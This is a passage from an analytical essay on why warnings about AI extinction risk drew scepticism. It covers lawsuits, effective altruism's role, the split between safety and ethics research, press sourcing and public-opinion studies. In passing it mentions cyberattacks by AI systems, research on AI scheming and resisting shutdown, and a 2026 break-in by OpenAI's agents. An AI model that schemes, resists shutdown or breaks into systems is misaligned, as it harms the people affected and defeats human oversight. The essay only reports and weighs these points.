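The plaintiffs cite the company heads' own warnings as evidence against their companies. They quote Amodei's 25% figure and Musk's 2023 remark to Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". They also quote Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". The plaintiffs argue that Altman therefore knew about the danger and went ahead. Critics of hype could also quote his remark, because it pairs the danger with a business opportunity. The plaintiffs wrote that "no other industry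 is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they also rely on documented cyberattacks by AI systems.

The suit makes it less plausible that warnings are profitable for a company, at least those given now. If, to use invented numbers, an order to stop development would cost a company $500 billion, and its leader's quotations raised the chance of such an order by one in a thousand, the warnings would cost the company $500 million on average. They would have to bring in more than that to be worthwhile as advertising. Nobody knows the real figures, and no court has ruled on the case. The suit is weaker evidence about older statements, since Altman can't have weighed the risk of this lawsuit in 2015, six months before OpenAI existed.

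Meta is also a defendant, although Zuckerberg had spent years playing down the danger. That did not protect his company from being sued, so warning may add less legal risk than the suit suggests. If the court treats the quotations as proof that the companies knew the risks, their lawyers will advise every company head to stop talking about catastrophe, and researchers will then be unable to tell whether an executive is silent because he is reassured or because of legal advice.

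## Did ties to effective altruism reduce academic support?

LeCun's remark about paranoid followers of effective altruism repeated an old suspicion. Long before companies sold chatbots, some academics distrusted warnings about AI because the people making them seemed to belong to a movement.

Many of the people who warned about AI risk had ties to two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism began among philosophy graduate students in England who asked how a person could do the most good with limited money and time. Its members bought malaria nets, and some took highly paid jobs to give more away. Many later concluded that preventing human extinction would do even more good, because it would protect everyone who might live in the future. The rationalist community grew around LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded to discuss clear thinking.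 According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent safety researchers credit his writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field.

These movements paid for much of the early work because few others would. American government agencies had little appetite for alignment research, so nonprofits turned to donors who were already worried. Open Philanthropy, the best known of these, now calls itself Coefficient Giving and has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the magazine's criticism of the field more credible, if anything.)

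The movements also supplied staff. 80,000 Hours, a careers site for effective altruists, told readers that AI risk was important, tractable and neglected, and its job board directed them to jobs at nonprofits and at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests the companies' most capable models, hired people from those companies and from effective altruist organisations. Funders and researchers often lived and worked in the same few buildings around San Francisco. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders could not easily check this.

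David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". They disliked both the ideas and the people associated with them. LessWrong carries posts about transhumanism and eugenics alongside technical work. Krueger wrote there that the site's unsupported claims led some established researchers to place its users on "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most certain. Many researchers dislike philosophical arguments about AI from anyone, so it is hard to tell how much of this suspicion was about effective altruism.

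### How the community works

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University began studying the people behind these ideas. They started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, a charity set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, as Ahmed explains in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*. Their 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday*, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", argues that effective altruists and people who studied existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge.

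A summary from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, lists the four activities analysed. Web forums and career advice bring in newcomers, mostly from computing, mathematics, physics and philosophy, who tend to read the same few books. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive add urgency. Researchers often post their papers on the forums without peer review, so that others can build on them quickly. Prize competitions offer money for work on the community's chosen problems.

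Ahmed also interviewed people in the field and found most of them "very earnest". Some wore effective altruist merchandise while telling her they just liked the community. She describes computer science professors who used FTX money to get out of a semester's teaching and did not ask about the ideology behind it (Hendrix 2024, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts suggesting that a project should not mention its link to effective altruism. Researchers who later discover such a link have good reason to trust the project less than if its organisers had disclosed it.

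None of this shows whether the warnings are true. Researchers can test whether a given capable AI system would resist being switched off, no matter who first raised the question. The study is more useful for deciding how much weight to give the community's agreement, because people who read the same few books and rely on the same funders probably did not reach their conclusions independently.

Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to study other communities in depth, so they can't show that the one they studied is unusually closed. Most academic fields have their own favourite books and prizes, and people in them hire their friends. Contributors to the special issue of *First Monday* that contained the paper also reviewed one another's work. The editors told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged papers that seemed too negative about the computing community.

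### FTX and the news about money

Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous donor. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The Future Fund closed, so its grantees lost a major source of funding. Ahmed had wondered whether the community might dissolve, but in 2024 she found it "bigger than ever". Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years.

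AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022, before FTX collapsed, and again in 2023. Neither support for safety research nor the median estimate of extinction risk changed much. If the scandal discredited the warnings, the damage was too small to show up in these answers or something else offset it. ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX failed and could have raised concern by as much as the scandal lowered it. The survey questions were also about AI, not effective altruism, so a researcher who despised the movement could still have expressed support for more safety research.

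Journalists then looked more closely at the funding. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly essay on risk, the *Washington Post* reported in July 2023 that elite universities like Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". The newspaper quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". Ahmed says her team's work partly inspired this reporting. Jacob Metcalf, an editor of the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked how many other views this crowded out.

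The idea that such stories turned machine learning researchers against the warnings is only conjecture. AI Impacts compared logos on its survey invitations before the collapse, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison since.

### The objection from AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, objected most openly to effective altruism. Their own warnings included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru and Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, both lost their jobs in the dispute over the paper, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. Most people who later signed the pause letter suffered less for their warning.

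The pause letter cited their paper in support, and the four replied on 31 March 2023. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that harm from AI follows from "the acts of people and corporations" that deploy it. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, posted by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after her time at Google, asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

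The reply also addressed who had sent the letter. It called it unsurprising that a "longtermist organization" like the Future of Life Institute would write such a thing, but dismaying that so many computing professionals had signed. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute's ideology clearly counted against its letter, though the reply's four writers would presumably have rejected talk of digital minds from anyone.

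Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres developed this criticism in "The TESCREAL Bundle", another paper in the 2024 issue of *First Monday*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are all more or less utopian movements concerned with technology, reason or the far future. Torres belonged to them for ten years.

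Torres told Hendrix that the wish for profit can explain why Google and Microsoft put billions into AI, but that the founders' beliefs are needed to explain why anyone set out to build artificial general intelligence before there was a product to sell. Hassabis and Legg had moved in these circles before they started DeepMind, and effective altruism influenced both OpenAI and Anthropic. Believers expect superintelligence to bring either immortality and the colonisation of space or, if its values are wrong, everyone's death, so they both want to build it and fear it. Gebru and Torres trace the ideal of an improved humanity back to the eugenics movement, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as an explanation of how this goal came to dominate AI.

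Torres also objects to the term "existential risk". Longtermist philosophers use it for anything that would permanently stop humanity from fulfilling its potential, and some count becoming "posthuman" as part of that potential. Under this definition, enhanced descendants could replace *Homo sapiens* without it counting as an existential catastrophe, which most people who read a warning about extinction would not suspect.

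The historical part of the argument is a serious problem for the people who first warned about AI risk. Altman has said that Yudkowsky interested him and many others in artificial general intelligence, so people who warned about the technology may have helped start the race to build it. But the argument doesn't show that the technology is safe. An AI that killed everyone would be a disaster by any definition, and Hinton can fear that outcome without wanting to colonise space. Gebru and Torres accept that many employees of these companies reject the ideologies or have never heard of them.

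Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and asks whether the TESCREAL label tells us anything. It does not predict whether someone wants AI development to stop, since it covers both Yudkowsky, who does, and company founders who are rushing to develop it. Torres replies that even the most frightened members want superintelligence eventually and think only that humanity is not ready. That may be true of Yudkowsky, but the disagreement about whether to build a dangerous machine now is still important.

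### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Defenders of the warnings mostly answered the charge that they were a distraction, which company heads faced too. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before one can safely ignore it. On this principle, critics who call the danger hypothetical would also have to show that it is extremely improbable. A critic could respond that nobody knows the probability, and that the principle would make any sufficiently terrible story worth discussing.

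Some safety researchers also denied that the two subjects compete. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, points out that many principles for preventing an existential catastrophe have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics, so researchers could work on both together. It also acknowledges that much of the writing on existential risk was still informal and non-technical, as sceptical academics had complained.

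Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people, some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose the most convenient result afterwards.

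The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | +0.18 | – | – |
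| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these changes, an increase in concern, was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 points in May, the only result that supports the critics, was just short of significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. The simple average of the two experiments is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real. In every group, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

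The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers indifferent to bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about the critics' main worry, which is that foundations, lawmakers and universities have limited money and time. Participants could rate two dangers as equally serious, but a foundation that spends money on one has less to spend on the other. The participants were also members of the public, not doctoral students who had to choose one research topic.

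### How separate are the two camps?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In this sample, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. The figure would be near 50% if researchers chose co-authors at random, because the two camps are similar in size.

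It is less deep than the headline figure suggests, because 51% of the authors with at least two papers had keywords from both fields in their work. The 83.1% does not treat these mixed authors as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' stayed within their own camp. For every collaboration across the divide, that means about 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, and

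$$\frac{2.77 + 2.14}{2.77 + 2.14 + 1} \approx 0.831$$

The total contains only two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a camp. (A single keyword from the other list is enough to make a paper mixed, however, so not all of these people are really at home in both fields.)

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the safety and ethics camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this fragility comes from a few prolific authors who connect everyone in the network, not from hostility between the camps.

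The papers' content also shows both separation and overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety, many from the websites of safety organisations and AI companies. Ethics papers were more likely to mention injustice and facial recognition, while safety papers were more likely to mention catastrophic risks and technical attacks. Researchers in both fields worried about AI systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The abstracts became more alike over the years, mainly because those of safety papers became more like those of ethics papers. However, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

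The safety papers were most often about badly specified systems, including ordinary problems such as a model fitting its training data too closely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argued in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review of 383 safety papers, that presenting safety as a matter of existential risk could drive away researchers who care about it for other reasons. If they are right, the movement's reputation could reduce support for the field even among people who already do safety research.

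Part of the dispute is over who may use the word "safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers a simple definition that covers any project aiming to reduce harm from AI, and finds that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the term meant something narrower. Governments have used both senses. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) points out that a 2022 White House blueprint included discrimination under safety, while California's SB 1047 concentrated on mass casualties and large financial losses, so a model could satisfy either document and fail the other.

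### Outside the universities

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted entirely to AI safety. Many researchers instead publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding the usual conferences and journals: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

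Transformer argues that the field has lost scrutiny and public trust because of this isolation. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of neural networks "reinvent" methods that already exist. Another group compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They took the risk seriously but feared that a small circle of authors who expect superintelligence soon would read too much into ambiguous behaviour. This criticism is more useful than pointing to the field's donors, because other scientists can settle it by repeating the experiments.

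On the other hand, independence let the early researchers start without waiting for universities to approve of the subject. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, and Bostrom published his thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips in 2003. Russell's centre at Berkeley opened only in 2016. Waiting for approval might have delayed the work by a decade or more.

Independence also saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who talked to many academics as a doctoral student, now runs Apollo Research, a safety research nonprofit. He says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in machine learning is also worse than its reputation, since some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews.

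These reasons for working outside universities are weaker now than they were at the start. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and researchers in a hurry can post a paper online and still submit it to a conference. Many safety researchers already publish in mainstream venues. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely on safety at the 12 conferences they studied, almost as many as the 2,959 on ethics, though their keywords probably also included technical work by people with no connection to effective altruism.

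## Whom does the press quote and the public believe?

Few people read research papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Most hear about AI risk from the news, where journalists choose whose warning to print and how to describe the person giving it. Machine learning researchers read the news too. If coverage mostly quotes company heads, AI risk may look like an industry campaign even to people who know which scientists are worried.

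In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British news outlets. It announced the results under the title *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, compared with about 17% from universities and about 5% or 6% from government. (The announcement gives the 33% as a share of articles, but the institute's later work gives it as a share of unique sources.) Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, though some of these were presumably about his businesses rather than his warnings.

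For *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), the institute then searched 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Scholars with ties to industry made up 16% of the 300 but received 64.8% of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others. More than half of the scholars in each country had never appeared in these outlets' AI coverage. Twelve people accounted for 64.1% of the mentions. Nine of them had strong industry ties, and two were philosophers.

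The institute found no significant relation between a scholar's citations and their mentions in the news. Researchers judge one another partly by citations, so a machine learning researcher who read the newspaper in 2019 would often have seen colleagues whom the press valued more than the field did. However, all 300 scholars were among the most cited people in their country, so even the least cited was probably well respected.

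Companies may get their scientists into the news through their large press offices, but they also hire academics who are already prominent. Habit also affects whom reporters quote. One British journalist told the institute that when reporters find someone with "a plausible manner", they may keep going back to that person for too long.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, recorded which kinds of source were cited in 208 newspaper articles about AI. The articles appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. People from companies were cited in 155 articles, researchers and other experts without a company tie in 134, former company employees in 32, and activists in eight.

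Very few of these articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and almost none used the terms "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence". Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product discussed, 71% dwelt mainly on benefits, compared with 12% of those that cited nobody with such a stake. This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, because a reporter who sets out to write a favourable piece about a product will naturally call its makers. But it suggests that the American press was using companies as a source of optimism about AI less than a year before those companies' heads signed a statement about extinction.

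In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked for commercial technology companies. Her full report, *Selective Perspectives*, adds that 6% came from civil society organisations and that the newspaper covered Musk and Altman more than anyone else. Musk sued OpenAI and Altman at the end of that February, which must have increased coverage of both men.

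| Study | Coverage | What it counted | Industry | Academics and independent experts | Campaigners and civil society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters Institute, 2018 | Six British outlets | Unique sources | 33% | 17% (academics only) | – |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three American newspapers, 2021–2022 | Articles citing at least one such source | 75% | 64% | 4% |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | – | 6% |

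The studies counted different things, so the rise from 33% to 67% is not a trend. If an article quotes four company engineers and one professor, Barakat counts four people for industry and one for academia, while Vicsek and colleagues count one article for each. The only finding common to all the studies is that company people outnumber every other group. The two American studies also both found that campaigners seldom appear.

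Quoting companies does not always make coverage favourable. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of reporting in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The study found the reporting more critical than people had assumed.

### Whose warning was it?

Warnings about catastrophe made up a small part of AI news, and none of these studies counted who gave them. The coverage of the extinction statement in May 2023 gives some idea of who did. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn" and named Hinton and Bengio before Altman and Hassabis.

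Several outlets presented the statement differently. The *Washington Post*'s headline, which the American Bankruptcy Institute reposted, was *AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’ on Par with Nukes, Tech Leaders Say*. The story opened with "artificial intelligence scientists and tech executives" but named Altman first. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) attributed the statement to "industry professionals" and listed Altman and Hassabis ahead of Hinton. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* named Hinton first, but its headline attributed the warning to companies, suggested that it might be "more of the same hype", and did not mention that a nonprofit had organised it.

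Journalists had a good reason to lead with the company heads. Scientists often warn about new technology, but manufacturers rarely say that their own product might kill everyone. Still, a researcher who saw only the *Popular Science* headline could easily have taken the statement for corporate lobbying.

These few stories show that some of the press presented a statement led by scientists as an industry warning, but they do not show how common this was. Other stories gave scientists equal prominence, such as AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. Hinton also received enormous coverage when he left Google that month, so the public did not associate AI risk only with the company heads.

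### Two complaints about the coverage

AI researchers have complained about the press for years, but not always for the same reason. Some find its coverage of AI too frightening. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, who called the coverage "sensationalised crap". Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, heard similar complaints in private from many computer scientists and people in the industry, who felt reporters were obsessed with "killer robots".

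Others find the press too trusting. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, said that reporters "end up becoming a PR machine" for AI tools. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, published in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by two Princeton computer scientists, drew on more than 50 news stories. One of its examples is a *Financial Times* article about software that watches students during online exams. The article quoted almost nobody except the software's makers. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, writing in the *Washington Post* in 2022, urged journalists to hold companies to account instead of admiring "seemingly magical AI systems".

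Nielsen thinks the evidence mostly supports the second complaint. He cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that the press evaluated AI positively and treated it as an economic story. But nearly all the research he discusses predates the surge of coverage after ChatGPT. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, which found that only 13% were about positive uses of AI and that many warned of "impending dangers". Headlines may also be more alarming than the articles beneath them, in which case both groups of researchers could be right.

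Both complaints are about journalists exaggerating what AI can do. LeCun and Ng had objected to Musk's warnings on similar grounds. A researcher who thinks the press repeats companies' boasts without checking them has some reason to suspect it does the same with the companies' warnings.

Some academics talk to reporters to calm people down. Kate Devlin of King's College London, who studies the social side of AI, told the Reuters Institute that her goal was to "myth-bust", because the reality was more nuanced than the coverage suggested. If many scholars give interviews for this reason, the academics in the news will tend to sound less worried about AI than their colleagues are, and a worried scientist like Hinton will seem more unusual than he is.

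### What people think of AI scientists and companies

Americans rate AI scientists lower than other scientists, mainly because they think their work has unintended consequences. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked a representative panel of American adults about scientists in general, climate scientists and AI scientists. The questions covered five qualities:

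- **Credibility.** Whether people can believe what the scientists say.
- **Prudence.** Whether they take care to avoid doing harm.
- **Unbiasedness.** Whether they keep their own interests and politics out of their work.
- **Self-correction.** Whether they find and fix their mistakes.
- **Benefit.** Whether their work does people good.

AI scientists had the lowest overall score of the three groups. The difference came from one part of the prudence measure, the belief that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

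The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports that public ratings of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI spread through everyday life. Political ideology predicted people's opinions of AI scientists much less than their opinions of climate scientists. Dror Walter, who led the study, concluded that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

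People who rate AI scientists low on prudence may still believe their warnings, because recklessness is a different fault from incompetence or dishonesty. They may be more inclined to believe a scientist who says the technology could get out of control than one who says engineers will fix any problem. If so, the low score hurts LeCun's credibility more than Hinton's.

Warnings may have helped cause the low score. Hinton and Bengio told the public that their own field might be creating something it could not control, which is a serious unintended consequence. We can't test this because the survey has no ratings from before 2023. Respondents rated AI scientists as a group, so we also can't tell whether they would rate a retired professor differently from a scientist at OpenAI.

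People are also somewhat more likely to distrust AI companies than to trust them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a June 2025 poll of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In that poll, 42% believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, 33% believed that they do, and a quarter took neither side.

The question was about the motives of developers in general, not about their truthfulness or about Altman or Amodei in particular. A person who thinks Altman puts profit first might dismiss his warning as advertising or take it as an admission against his own interests. Only a poll about the warnings themselves could show which response is more common. The resignations and lawsuits of 2026 may have changed people's opinions of the companies since this poll.

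### Does the public care who is speaking?

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested whether a text's source matters to readers by changing the source it cited and almost nothing else. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could save energy in buildings, and two read that AI could soon use as much electricity as a whole country. Within each pair, one text attributed the facts to scientific research and the other to a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

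Participants then rated AI's expected effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved ratings from that baseline.

| Text | Attributed to a scientist | Attributed to the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content made a difference of about 50 points, and the source about one or two. Of the more than a dozen outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it. With that many outcomes, at least one such result would appear by chance about half the time.

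The experiment was large enough to take this null result seriously. With more than 400 people in a typical group, it had about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Javdani and Chang found when they swapped the names on economists' statements. Brodeur and colleagues also cite an earlier study of home heating, in which the wording of the message had an effect but the choice among four messengers did not.

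The two sources were not very different, however. Participants read "according to a recent scientific study" or "according to a recent news article", with no name, photograph or institution. The news version also reported scientists' findings, so it borrowed some of their authority. Participants had no obvious reason to think either source would mislead them. The experiment shows that ordinary readers don't much mind whether a fact about AI comes from a scientific study or a news article. It does not show how they would react to a claim by the head of an AI company, and a claim about a refrigerator is unlikely to raise the same suspicions as one about extinction.

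The experiment's texts about electricity use described a modest, concrete harm, but they also made people more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity in general, by about ten points.

### Musk, Hawking and Fox News

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of the danger, tested real warnings from famous people. In December 2022 it showed 500 Americans and Dutch people, in groups of 50, one of several media items. Its *Paper Summary* lists a video of Musk called "I Tried To Warn You", a CNN segment on Hawking, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Before and after seeing the item, participants named the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do so.

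Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. With 50 people per group, that range is probably too wide to be due to chance alone, so some items were more effective than others.

The two items featuring Musk and Hawking were videos, and the others were all articles. The observatory found that videos worked significantly better than articles. The famous speakers may have made the videos effective, or people may pay more attention to video. Separating these explanations would require filming an unknown person reading Musk's words, or having participants read a transcript of them.

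The study had no control group, and participants who had just watched a video about AI and extinction could guess the purpose of the second round of questions. The observatory also counted every upward move in the ranking as increased awareness and every downward move as no effect, so a participant who answered at random would sometimes have counted as a success.

In April 2023 the observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven items, and asked whether they trusted the outlet. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* gives these results:

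| Item | Ranked AI higher afterwards | Rise in estimated chance of extinction | Trusted the outlet at least somewhat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 points | over 80% |
| CNBC | 48% | about 9 points | over 80% |
| CNN | 48% | about 9 points | over 80% |
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | over 80% |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | – | about 4 points | – |
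| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 points | 62% |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 points | 55% |

The observatory concluded that warnings in trusted media have more effect. The second column supports this, since the gap between Fox News and the first four items is too large to be chance when the groups are combined. But the Fox News video raised people's estimates about as much as *The Economist* did. The items also differed in length, argument and speaker, and the observatory suggested that CNN, CNBC and *Time* may have done well because they featured famous people or professors. A better test would compare people who trust Fox News with people who do not, after both groups have seen the same item.

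The two *Time* articles come closest to a comparison of authors, because they appeared in the same magazine. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, wrote one. Yampolskiy, a computer science professor, wrote the other with Otto Barten, who directs the observatory that published these results. Yudkowsky's article raised estimates by 11 points and theirs by four, so readers evidently did not need a professor's name to take a warning seriously. But Yudkowsky's article was also much more extreme, demanding a worldwide shutdown of large AI training runs, and with 50 readers each, part of the difference could be luck.

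### The subject of the warning

If the public mainly distrusted the messengers, people who reject the extinction statement should say so. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. About 31% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations into themes:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
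| --- | --- |
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

None of the themes was distrust of Altman, Musk or anyone else. The most common objection, that other problems matter more, came largely from the statement's wording, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war and so leads people to say that those are worse. Many respondents mentioned climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among those who disagreed, 43% of the younger half raised the objection about other problems, compared with 28% of the older half.

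This is only modest evidence that the messengers did not matter. As Rethink Priorities pointed out, people do not always know why they hold an opinion. Few will say that they reject a claim because they dislike who made it. Respondents were also reacting to a sentence, and those who had never heard of its signatories could not have distrusted them.

Another theory is that the public ignores AI risk because the people warning about it are mostly white men with technical backgrounds. If so, women should be less receptive to their warnings than men. In Rethink Priorities' earlier surveys, women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI, and more supportive of regulation and a pause.

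*From Catastrophic to Concrete* compared messages on six themes, without attributing them to speakers, and existential risk came last. Participants saw four of the 18 short messages at a time, three on each theme overall, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. The theme mattered more than the style of persuasion. Messages that described a risk worked better than appeals to consensus, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade the public with a long list of signatures.

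The method makes people choose between messages, so it ranks them without showing how persuasive each one is. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade many people. The method also measures willingness to act, and someone may believe that AI could end humanity but see no point in signing a petition.

Google searches suggest something similar. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. None of the famous signatories had prompted a comparable rise in searches. But low search numbers don't prove that people ignored the signatories, because someone who has read a clear report about a warning may have no reason to search for it.

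### Concern has grown anyway

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written in late 2025, put concern about losing control of AI at around 60% in various polls. The questions differed, so concern may not have risen by 13 points. Some of the concern in September may have been a reaction to Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown that month, or to the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July.

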